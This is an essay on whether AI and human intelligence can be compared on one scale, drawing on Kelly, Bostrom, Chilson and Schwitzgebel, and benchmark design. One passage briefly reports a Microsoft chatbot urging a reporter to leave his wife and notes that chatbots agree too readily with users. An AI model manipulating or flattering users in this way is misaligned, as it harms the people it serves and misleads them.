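# Is AI Smarter or Dumber than Humans? Whether Intelligence Can Be Compared on One Scale

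## What it would take to rank minds from dumber to smarter

People usually compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human intelligence by ranking them, asking whether AI is smarter than humans, when it will be, and by how much. *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024), an Axios article, reported that in April 2024 Elon Musk predicted an AI "smarter than any one human, probably, by the end of next year", while Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, said that human-level AI was still far off. Some of the researchers Axios interviewed doubted that there was any such date to predict. Blake Richards, a professor of computer science and neuroscience at McGill University, pointed out that "smart" has no widely accepted definition, so researchers have no general test for it. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, thought it was "a silly question" to ask whether AI is smarter or dumber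 than anything else, including people.

Behind the everyday question stand three claims, which people rarely state separately:

- Intelligence has one dimension, so any two minds have an order on it, as any two people have an order by height.
- Humans are the right reference point on that dimension, the mark at which a machine stops being dumber and starts being smarter.
- If either of those claims is false, "smarter than" means nothing.

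Musk's forecast assumes that intelligence can be measured along a single dimension and that humans mark a point on it. Cho rejects the single dimension, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) concludes directly from this rejection that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

Things that differ along several dimensions can still sometimes be ranked. A person's size has at least two dimensions, height and weight, and no law of nature fixes how many kilograms offset a centimetre. There may therefore be no answer to whether a tall thin man is bigger than a short heavy one, but both are bigger than a toddler.

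Losing the human reference point does even less harm. The Celsius scale puts zero at the freezing point of water for convenience, but an oven is hotter than a fridge wherever zero is. Similarly, people could stop using humans as a reference point and still say that one machine is smarter than another. A human bias in the choice of tasks would be more serious because it would change the scale itself, not just a reference point on it.

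### The linear picture

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use "linear model of intelligence" to mean the assumption that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. They reject the model but document how common it is. The model dates back to the early years of computing.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing, ranked imagined machines from less to more intelligent. Good (1962), in *The Scientist Speculates*, began with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and that a further small percentage increase in cost would bring them to "the baby Newton and better". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent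 Machine*, put the ultraintelligent machine at the top, defining it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

The usual word today is superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

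None of these definitions needs a single scale. Good's covers a machine that is ahead of every person in every intellectual activity, which can be checked without adding the activities up. Bostrom's versions are a little weaker ("practically every", "virtually all") but have the same form. The scale comes in when people describe how AI would reach that point. Bostrom writes of AI systems that start far below "the human baseline", reach rough parity with it, later match the combined intellect of humanity, and then go further. A system that is better than people at some things and worse at others needs a position on that route too, and it can't be worked out from the definitions. Good described such a case in the same 1965 text, where he observed that computers calculate faster and more accurately than people but that people have more imagination. He thought this was why a chess player could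 already use a computer to good effect.

The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at about the human level across a wide range of tasks. Google DeepMind, in a 2025 statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The expert surveys in Bostrom (2014), *Superintelligence*, asked instead about "human-level machine intelligence", which can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. These sources differ on which humans set the standard. Good uses the cleverest person at each activity, the surveys use a typical person, and the DeepMind statement doesn't specify. Bostrom adds that some researchers, when interviewers asked them when AI would reach a "human level", found the term ill-defined or misleading. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has written at length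 on AGI, holds that the concept has no intrinsic tie to human characteristics, and that the literature concentrates on the human level because it is a more concrete target.

### Profiles, weights and dominance

Measurement usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. For a mark of "human level" they take the human baseline, which is the score of a sample of people on the same tasks. One benchmark gives one number, and even that number can hide a good deal. Dr. Fill, a crossword program, scored in the top quarter of an otherwise human field at a 2012 American tournament. As Bostrom recounts, it solved perfectly the puzzle that humans rated the hardest, and a couple of puzzles with backward spelling or diagonal answers defeated it. (Researchers now call this kind of unevenness jaggedness.)

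An ability profile lists a system's or person's measured levels on several separate abilities. To turn a profile into one number, someone has to choose a weighting, which sets how much each ability counts. As an invented example, suppose there are only three abilities, each scored from 0 to 100.

| | Calculation | Recall | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, planning counts half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
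| System A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| Person P | 60 | 60 | 70 | 63.3 | 65 |
| System B | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 82.5 |

The two columns use the same scores for A and P and differ only in the weights. With equal weights, A is smarter than P by 66.7 to 63.3. With weights of 0.25 for calculation, 0.25 for recall and 0.5 for planning, P is smarter by 65 to 57.5.

Let c, r and p be the weights of calculation, recall and planning, all positive and adding up to 1. A's lead over P is then 30c + 20r − 40p. If planning gets a third of the weight or less, A comes first however the rest is divided between calculation and recall. If planning gets more than three sevenths, about 43%, P comes first. Between those two values, the order depends on the split between calculation and recall. People can therefore agree on how to rank A and P without agreeing on exact weights, as long as they roughly agree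 on how much planning matters.

They also have to agree on the formula. An average lets a high score in calculation make up for a poor one in planning, and some people will think it shouldn't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention composite scores that penalize serious incompetence in an important task. The geometric mean (multiply the three scores and take the cube root) does this mildly. It gives A 60 and P 63.2, which reverses their order even though the three abilities still count equally.

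System B, by contrast, scores 35 points higher than P in calculation, 25 in recall and 5 in planning, so its weighted average is at least 5 points higher under any positive weights. Its geometric mean is also higher, as is its total under any other formula in which a higher score on an ability always raises the total. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. B therefore dominates P, and it also dominates A, which is not human either.

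Mathematicians distinguish total orders from partial orders. In a total order, for any two items, either one ranks above the other or they tie. Heights form a total order, and so do the totals that any single weighting produces. In a partial order, the rankings that exist are consistent with one another, but some pairs have none. Dominance yields a partial order, with B above both A and P, and no ranking between A and P. Under the linear model, minds have, at least roughly, a total order. Someone who rejects that model can still accept a partial order, in which "smarter than" is true of some pairs, false of others and undefined for the rest.

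Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument against a single score is that whatever "Model X" someone builds to produce one number, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. This is right for A and P. But any model that uses the same three abilities and rewards higher levels will rank B above P, though the size of B's lead can vary. To reverse the order, a critic has to add an ability at which P is better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer several candidates, including grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues, which they say also require intelligence.

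Dominance quickly becomes rare as the list of abilities grows. If two minds are equally likely to be ahead on each ability, independently of the others, the chance that one of them is ahead on all of them is one in four with three abilities and one in 512 with ten. Dominance will be far more common if abilities rise and fall together, as test scores do in people, a pattern psychologists summarise with a general factor. How often "smarter than" has a clear answer therefore depends partly on how closely abilities are correlated, which is an empirical question.

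Dominance is rare, and phrases such as "virtually all" and "most" relax the requirement by allowing exceptions. Someone must then decide which exceptions are small enough to ignore, which is again a judgement about weights. Counting tasks does not avoid this judgement. System A is ahead of P on two abilities out of three, so by a count it does better at "most" of them, even though it is 40 points behind in planning. If a test designer now splits planning into travel, budgets and emergencies, and A is behind on each, A leads on only two abilities out of five and no longer does better at "most" of them.

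### What the scores would have to mean

The calculations above assumed that a 10-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale. Whether it does depends on the type of scale, and temperature can illustrate each type. Someone who touches several cups of water and lines them up from coldest to hottest has an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. A Celsius thermometer has an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so differences are meaningful, but multiples are not. Water at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 10, and on a Fahrenheit thermometer the same two readings are 68 and 50. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale, on which multiples are also meaningful, because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins the two readings are about 293 and 283, a difference of about 3.5%.

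"Smarter than" requires only an ordinal scale. "AI has closed half the gap to humans" requires an interval scale, and "twice as smart" requires a ratio scale. Weighted averages also require more than order. Suppose psychologists trust the planning test to rank test-takers correctly but not to space them correctly. Then the planning scores of 30, 70 and 75 for A, P and B could equally be 30, 85 and 90. With equal weights, P now leads A by 68.3 to 66.7, so the earlier result no longer holds. The only comparison in the example that holds with ordinal scores is B's dominance over A and P, because dominance depends only on the order within each ability.

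The idea of an intelligence explosion also requires more than a ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly note that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it has a linear ordering. But an ordinal scale records only the order of the scores, so anyone may replace them with their logarithms, which turns an exponential curve into a straight line.

Multiples make sense for some kinds of improvement. Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, from a collective one, which combines many smaller intellects, and a quality one, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Time has a true zero, so "ten times faster" is well defined. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, says that a person running at ten times the speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but that it is "not obvious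 how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor". Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary intellectual attainments, they could have an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". His guess avoids the problem of multiplying intelligence because the doubling applies to money.

There are four competing views on how to compare people and machines. Some people argue that AI is a different kind of intelligence, which cannot be ranked as smarter or dumber than ours. Others argue that measuring AI systems by human standards gives a distorted picture of what they can and cannot do. Against both views, some researchers maintain that one overall measure still makes sense, and others would drop the overall score and compare people and machines ability by ability. The four groups disagree about whether the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together, whether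 people and AI systems fit on the same scale, whether AI's current unevenness will last, and which decisions need an overall ranking.

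## The view that AI is different, neither smarter nor dumber

The best-known statement of this view is Kevin Kelly's 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Kelly was replying to people who expect AI to become so much smarter than humans that it takes their jobs and then drives them to extinction. He thinks these people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that rises from small animals to geniuses and could keep rising. He sees it as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, including deduction, spatial reasoning, and short- and long-term memory, each with its own range from weak to strong.

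Most of Kelly's evidence comes from animals. If intelligence had one dimension, zoologists should be able to rank very different animals by it. Kelly lists eight, including a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and knows of no evidence that they can be ranked this way. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, far more than any human could, but it is dim in other ways. A writer at The New Atlantis, discussing Kelly's essay, makes the same point about dogs, crows and chimps, which are equally well adapted to very different niches.

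Kelly also compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. He points out that every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so cockroaches are as highly evolved as humans. But equally evolved species can still differ in ability, as cheetahs and tortoises do in speed. The eight animals are better evidence, though they only show that some animals have no clear order, and few people would hesitate to rank the gorilla above a clam.

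Kelly next claims that humans don't have general-purpose minds. Human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and he places it in a corner of the space of possible minds. He expects AI to be specialised too, because a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He concludes that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this to physical work, where machines as a class have long been able to run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average human at everything that person does.

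The point about trade-offs is limited because it holds only for designs with the same resources, and developers can give a new system far more computing power than an old one. It also compares general machines with specialist machines, while the question here is whether a general machine can beat people, who aren't specialists at most things either.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He noted that Kelly makes two claims, that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Felten leaves open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions. Developers have mostly built separate solutions to separate problems, but they might one day find a single capability that outperforms people at nearly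 everything.

Felten rejects the conclusion that "smarter" is meaningless. Playing center field in baseball requires running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league center fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten because their profiles dominate his, meaning that each of them is far better than him at every one of these skills.

Kelly's own forecast supports Felten. When Kelly predicts that no one entity will do everything better than people, he treats such an entity as conceivable. If somebody built it, it would be odd to insist that calling it smarter meant nothing. Kelly has therefore given reasons to think that nothing will ever be smarter than humans in this sense, but he has not shown that the phrase is meaningless. He is also less certain than his title suggests, conceding near the end of the essay that he could be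 wrong and that somebody might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence.

Kelly makes a similar slip with flight. Inventors copied birds at first, but the fixed wing and propeller gave them a kind of flying that no animal uses. He expects AI to be "alien" in the same way, different from us and not smarter. But an aeroplane is both different from a bird and faster than one, though it is worse at landing on a branch. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the alien features of language models, makes the general point that an AI system can be radically non-human and still be compared with people on reasoning, planning or learning.

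A commenter on Felten's post found the baseball example too convenient, because everybody more or less knows the component skills of a center fielder, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. This is a better objection than Kelly's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop it in detail. It matters more if machines and humans have different patterns of ability, which there are good reasons to expect.

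### Why machine minds would differ from ours

Kelly attributes the difference to what computers and brains are made of. Real computers have limited time and memory, so he thinks only something very like brain tissue could think very much like a brain. Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, gives a more detailed explanation in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He argues that a mind's character comes from the problems it has to solve, and that three limits shape all the problems humans face.

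One limit is time, since a person has fewer than a million hours of experience to learn from. Some things must be learned much faster, because anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. People therefore depend on strong inductive biases, which are influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. Evolution supplied some of these biases. AI developers can usually get more data instead. The language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need over 5,000 years to say that much.

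Human computation is also limited, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. Griffiths illustrates the effect of this limit with the Rubik's cube. Computer scientists have shown that 20 moves are enough to solve the cube from any position, but the shortest solutions have little structure and fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals, such as finishing one side. Their method fits in a booklet.

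Computer scientists call the theory behind such choices rational metareasoning. In the classical theory of rationality, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. In metareasoning, the agent first picks a way of thinking, judging it by the expected utility of the action it leads to, minus a penalty for the time and computation the thinking takes. By this measure, a 50-move solution that a person can remember may be better than a 20-move solution that nobody can remember. An AI system with plenty of computing power has less need of subgoals, which may be why expert Go players could not see the purpose of some machine moves and found them alien.

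The remaining limit is communication. People can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language, teaching, writing and institutions. Developers can copy what one machine has learned into another, and Griffiths suggested that such machines might do without language and teaching. But the most widely used AI systems learn from text that people wrote. They pick up many of the things people developed because of human limits, even though they don't have those limits themselves, so they may seem more human than their design alone would suggest.

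Griffiths concludes that AI has "a different flavor of intelligence". His account gives a convincing reason to expect AI and humans to have different strengths, but it doesn't rule out comparing them. He treats human problems as a subset of the problems that machines might face, because a machine can also be short of time, computing power and communication. An autonomous space probe would be short of all three. Researchers can therefore give machines the problems that people face and compare how well each does.

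They may still disagree about what counts as doing better. The lookup table solves the Rubik's cube in fewer moves than the human method but needs more memory. Someone who cares only about short solutions will rank the table first, but someone who also cares about memory may not.

*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, a February 2026 article from the University of Western Australia, calls the comparison "a category error", arguing that human intelligence emerges from cooperation, diversity and shared meaning. But the article also claims that there is no evidence that machines can take part in this collective side of cognition. If that is right, machines are worse than people at something important, which could not be true if the comparison were a category error.

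### From "human level" to strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel begin by arguing that "human level" is a poor standard for three reasons. First, it shifts, because people revise it when machines reach it. Chess mastery once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect, but people stopped treating it that way once computers achieved it. Second, it is vague, because nobody has said how a system's strengths should offset its weaknesses. Third, it is arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, so it is unclear why humans rather than apes should set the standard. Humans learn language easily but have small working memories and do arithmetic slowly, so a standard modelled on them will favour what they happen to be good at.

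These faults would matter less if a single underlying capacity produced good performance on all kinds of tasks, since researchers could try to measure that capacity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even people have one, drawing on the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. They give vision as their own example. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it's not clear why this should belong to the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of intelligence would also be a problem, because it makes up a large part of most people's cognition and of AI research.

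They propose instead that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The broader the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. No being can achieve its goals in every environment. Humans would fail at almost all their plans in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and they can't detect electrical fields in water. Judging a language model by how it performs on a server without power in the desert would be as unfair as judging humans by their ability to echolocate like dolphins.

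There are many possible goals and environments, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide them into types or to decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect every Model X to have a Model Y that is about as plausible, and they call any single score for general intelligence arbitrary.

This argument builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) describes chatbots such as ChatGPT as "savant systems", which combine extreme capabilities with significant deficits. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds and draw on much of the internet to answer a question, but they also make things up, agree too readily with their users and sometimes behave erratically. In 2023, for example, a Microsoft chatbot urged a reporter who was testing it to leave his wife.

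Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system that nobody could tell apart from a normal human by its behaviour on cognitive tasks. She doubts that chatbots will ever fit this description. Developers would have to fix all the deficits and also make the systems worse at what they do best, which they have no reason to do just to meet a definition. People who expect human-like AI to arrive first, as a sign that superintelligence is near, may therefore never see that sign.

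This argument counts against one milestone but is compatible with a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare progress on a linear scale to climbing a mountain. Every climber who reaches the top passes the three-quarter mark, though not all of them take the same path. Similarly, a system could pass through a human level of overall intelligence without ever having a human pattern of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. Schneider isn't committed to that denial. She still defines superintelligence as AI that outsmarts humans in every way possible, and she thinks a savant system might become superintelligent.

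Chilson and Schwitzgebel have some reservations about the word "savant", which recalls an old stereotype of autistic people. They introduce the terms "familiar intelligence", which resembles ours, and "strange intelligence", which doesn't. The resemblance can be outward, when a system acts as people do, or inward, when it also uses the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only the outward kind. Both kinds are matters of degree. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even octopuses have to find food and mates. AI doesn't, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it the strangest intelligence that humans have met.

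A mind is strange to the extent that it differs from ours, so a strange mind could be worse than a human one at everything, or better at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mix of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely, since different mechanisms usually fail at different tasks. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about AI systems and doesn't follow from the meaning of "strange".

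### Bizarre errors and IQ scores

If AI is strange intelligence, some common ways of judging it are unreliable, including the IQ tests that enthusiasts sometimes cite. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that language models can score above the human average on these tests but deny that this makes the models intelligent in general. In people, the puzzle-solving that the tests measure may go along with a broader set of abilities, but nobody can assume that it does in a machine. Similarly, a person with a huge vocabulary can probably write well, but a dictionary contains even more words and can't write.

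Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a system because of one absurd error. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the image classifier, a program that assigns labels such as "strawberry" or "poodle" to pictures. Researchers can alter a correctly labelled picture so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier gets it wrong. They call these altered pictures adversarial examples. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, because they work well on natural images but are exposed as fake when tested on unusual ones.

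Andrew Ilyas and colleagues interpreted the same errors differently in 2019. Their experiments indicated that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that the classifiers are responding reasonably, by an alien process. They compare adversarial examples to optical illusions. People repeatedly misjudge illusions in ways that might look ridiculous to a being that wasn't subject to them, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

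The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that one bizarre mistake proves a system stupid. It is less good as a defence of the classifiers, because a person who suspects an illusion can check with a ruler, while a simple classifier has no second way to check. The 2019 result also fits one complaint Goodfellow and colleagues made, that classifiers were not learning the true concepts behind the labels. A program that relies on patterns people cannot see may well have learned something other than what they mean by "strawberry".

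Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that some critics assume a linear model, on which one egregious error would show that a system is nowhere near our level. Some may, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist they cite as a critic, evidently does not. In *AI versus the clumsy human mind*, he calls intelligence "a multidimensional variable" and says that machines are already far ahead of people at some things and far behind at others. Someone who rejects a single scale can still find a particular error alarming, for instance because an attacker could cause it on purpose.

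Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that failure on one task, or a small range of tasks, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. By their own definition, a system is less generally intelligent if it fails at many different goals in many different environments.

### When arbitrary weights matter

The central argument is that AI and humans can't be ranked because scores of intelligence are arbitrary. But even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that every single score depends on arbitrary choices, the order of two scores may not. That order is in doubt only if some reasonable choice would reverse it.

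Inflation is a useful comparison. There is no single correct basket of goods, and the inflation rate statisticians report depends on the basket they pick. But if every price has gone up, the cost of living has risen whatever is in the basket. If salt has become cheaper and everything else has gone up, the cost of living has still risen for any basket a household would actually buy.

There is a simple condition for when this happens with abilities. Suppose a machine is ahead of a person by d points on every ability where it leads, and behind by D points on all the others. Let w be the share of the total weight that goes to the abilities where it is behind. Its lead in the weighted average is then

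(1 − w)d − wD,

which is positive whenever w is less than d/(d + D).

Suppose a machine leads a person by 20 points on some abilities and trails by 60 on the rest. The machine scores higher overall whenever its weak abilities get less than a quarter of the total weight. It leads by 12 points if they get 10% and by 4 if they get 20%, so people who choose those two weights disagree about the score but agree about the order. If the weak abilities get 40%, the person leads by 12 points. If 40% is as reasonable as 10%, the question of which is smarter has no answer, and the argument from arbitrary weights succeeds.

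Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that nobody can say which weightings are reasonable. The possible goals are endless, so whenever a machine seems to beat people, a critic can describe another goal at which people do better. This reply proves too much, because it would also prevent us from saying that a person is smarter than a thermostat. The thermostat is better at keeping a room at 20 degrees for ten years without a break.

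Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't go that far. They grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and they define general intelligence by its breadth. They have therefore ranked humans above chess programs in general intelligence, using the method described here of checking that the plausible measures agree. They add that insisting on success at the tasks humans favour, which are a small part of all possible tasks, would be anthropocentric. That is a reason to use a longer list of tasks, but a longer list would do little to improve a chess program's ranking.

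The philosopher Tim Crane rejects the scale for a different reason. In the interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), he says that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like rationality or morality. People use it to judge how well someone thinks or acts in a given context, and he argues that it has no hidden nature for scientists to find. Crane concludes that there is no single scale for people, machines and animals, and no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

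He may be right about the hidden nature, but evaluations can be comparative. People often judge one decision more rational than another without any natural scale of rationality. If a machine gave better answers than the best human experts in practically every field, people could make that judgment too, and Bostrom's definition requires little more.

The view is most persuasive about the comparison most people have in mind, between people and the AI systems they use. When Felten wrote his post, he thought machines had for years been better than people at some aspects of intelligence and worse at others, and he expected this to continue for quite a while. If so, which is smarter depends on how much weight each aspect gets, and reasonable people can disagree about the weights by a lot. AI can still make real progress, because a new system that is better than its predecessor at everything is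 smarter than its predecessor, even if neither can be clearly ranked against people. So Schneider can consistently hold that AI "continues to get smarter" without saying where it stands relative to us.

Some researchers would drop the question even where it has an answer. Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, calls it "actively harmful" to ask whether humans or machines are more intelligent, because what matters for understanding either is how they differ in kind. This seems right about understanding, since a ranking does not show how a system works or where it will fail. But a ranking that does not help with understanding can still be true, just as a patient can be tall even if a doctor learns nothing useful from their height.

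Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel all expect people to keep some advantages. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is likely as long as human and machine architectures differ. If they are right, no machine will match people at everything, but it could still become clear which is smarter, depending on which advantages people keep. Few would doubt that machines were smarter if people were still better only at folding laundry, but many more would if people were still better at noticing that a plan had gone wrong.

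## The view that measuring AI against humans distorts what we see

Alan Turing considered this complaint in 1950, in the paper that proposed his test. He pointed out that a person pretending to be a machine would do badly, because their slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give them away. A machine might likewise fail the test because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing thought this a strong objection, but he replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passes, which leaves open what to conclude when a machine fails.

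Most benchmarks still use people as a reference, though few now ask a machine to pass for a person. Designers may choose tasks that people can do or care about. Researchers may then test machines under conditions that suit people better, and compare the results with the scores of a particular sample of people. Care at one of these stages doesn't make up for a mistake at another. A wide range of tasks is of little use if the test stops a machine from using its memory, and fair conditions don't help much if the people in the baseline weren't trying.

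### Lessons from animals

Psychologists who compare animal species faced this problem earlier. In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised their colleagues for arranging living species on a ladder leading up to humans, as if a rat were an early stage of a monkey. An animal's place on such a ladder depends on how close it seems to us, which may have little to do with its abilities.

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam describe how California ground squirrels chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies. This hides their scent from snakes, and people find it clever. The same squirrels freeze in front of cars, which people find stupid. Desmond and Haslam attribute the freezing to a fixed response that usually protects squirrels from predators that notice movement. They conclude that intelligence is a label people give to behaviour that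 surprises them, and that they model it on human success.

This goes a little too far, because a squirrel that gets run over has failed at something it needs to do, whatever people expected of it. But an animal's failure in surroundings it didn't evolve for is poor evidence of how well it copes elsewhere.

Observers can also misjudge the humans in the comparison. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human competence. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that AI researchers have thought hard about whether machines deserve their scores, but have rarely been as sceptical about how they select and score the human performance used for comparison.

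*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, applies this to grammar tests. A critic may expect a language model to be almost perfect before granting that it has a human command of grammar, while ignoring the mistakes people make. If the critic excuses people's errors as slips, some of the model's errors may deserve the same excuse. Otherwise the critic should test people under matched conditions and count their errors too.

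### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance. A student's exam performance can exceed their competence if they cheat, or fall short of it if they panic. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asking when a machine's strange failures reflect a deep difference in capacity from humans and when they are superficial.

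Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence in a way that also fits machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction. When a model does well, researchers ask whether it really has the ability, but when it does badly, they tend to conclude that it doesn't. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit "auxiliary oversight" because researchers overlook auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure other than a lack of the ability being tested.

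One of their examples concerns sentences with nested clauses, in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than language models on such sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen repeated the comparison in 2023 with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

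Other cases are harder to settle. Webb and colleagues gave language models letter puzzles in which the solver sees how ABC changed and must change MNO the same way. The models matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run a program. The two groups disagree about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy or only something this test requires.

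People can excuse almost any failure this way, so researchers need to tell good excuses from bad ones. Millière and Rathkopf suggest two conditions for a good excuse. The extra demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the demand and testing again, as Lampinen did. To check the second, they must decide what the ability includes, which they can't determine by experiment.

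Extra computation is especially hard to classify. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone making lamps. The person was putting glow sticks into jars and needed larger jars, and the model had to say which was too big. After a few rounds of internal processing the model preferred "jars", and after more rounds it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". They think the model had the ability but needed more computation to show it, which is reasonable here. But if ideal conditions include unlimited computation, a program that tries every possible line of play is a perfect chess player, and few people would call it clever. A claim about competence therefore needs some limit on resources, and it isn't obvious that people and machines should have the same limit.

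The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people, however well it does. They use addition to illustrate that competence depends on whether a method works on new cases. A system that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but one that has learned a general method can, even if no human uses that method. The primatologist Frans de Waal used the word "anthropodenial" in a similar complaint about how people judge animals, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to people who dismiss a machine's capacity because it doesn't look human.

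Turing's reply answers mechanistic chauvinism well, because passing a demanding test shows that a machine's method works. It doesn't help with auxiliary oversight, which concerns machines that fail such tests.

### Tasks that people can solve

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, involves people at all three points. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan.

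The designers allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge. Players may need to know that objects persist and collide, that some shapes are symmetrical, and that some things pursue goals. They don't need language, numbers or cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers also tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. Games that failed went back to their developers.

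A filter of this kind affects any comparison between people and machines. Suppose people can do 60 of 100 tasks and a machine can also do 60, but only 40 of the tasks can be done by both. They tie on the full set. If the test keeps only the tasks people can do, people score 100% and the machine 67%. If it keeps only the tasks the machine can do, the scores are reversed. In terms of the weights discussed earlier, the first filter gives zero weight to tasks only the machine can do, and the second gives zero weight to tasks only people can do.

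ARC Prize deliberately excludes games that no human can do, because they are irrelevant to its stated goal of measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. It defines human-level AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This makes the games a good test of whether AI still lacks some human abilities, but they can't show whether it has abilities that humans don't.

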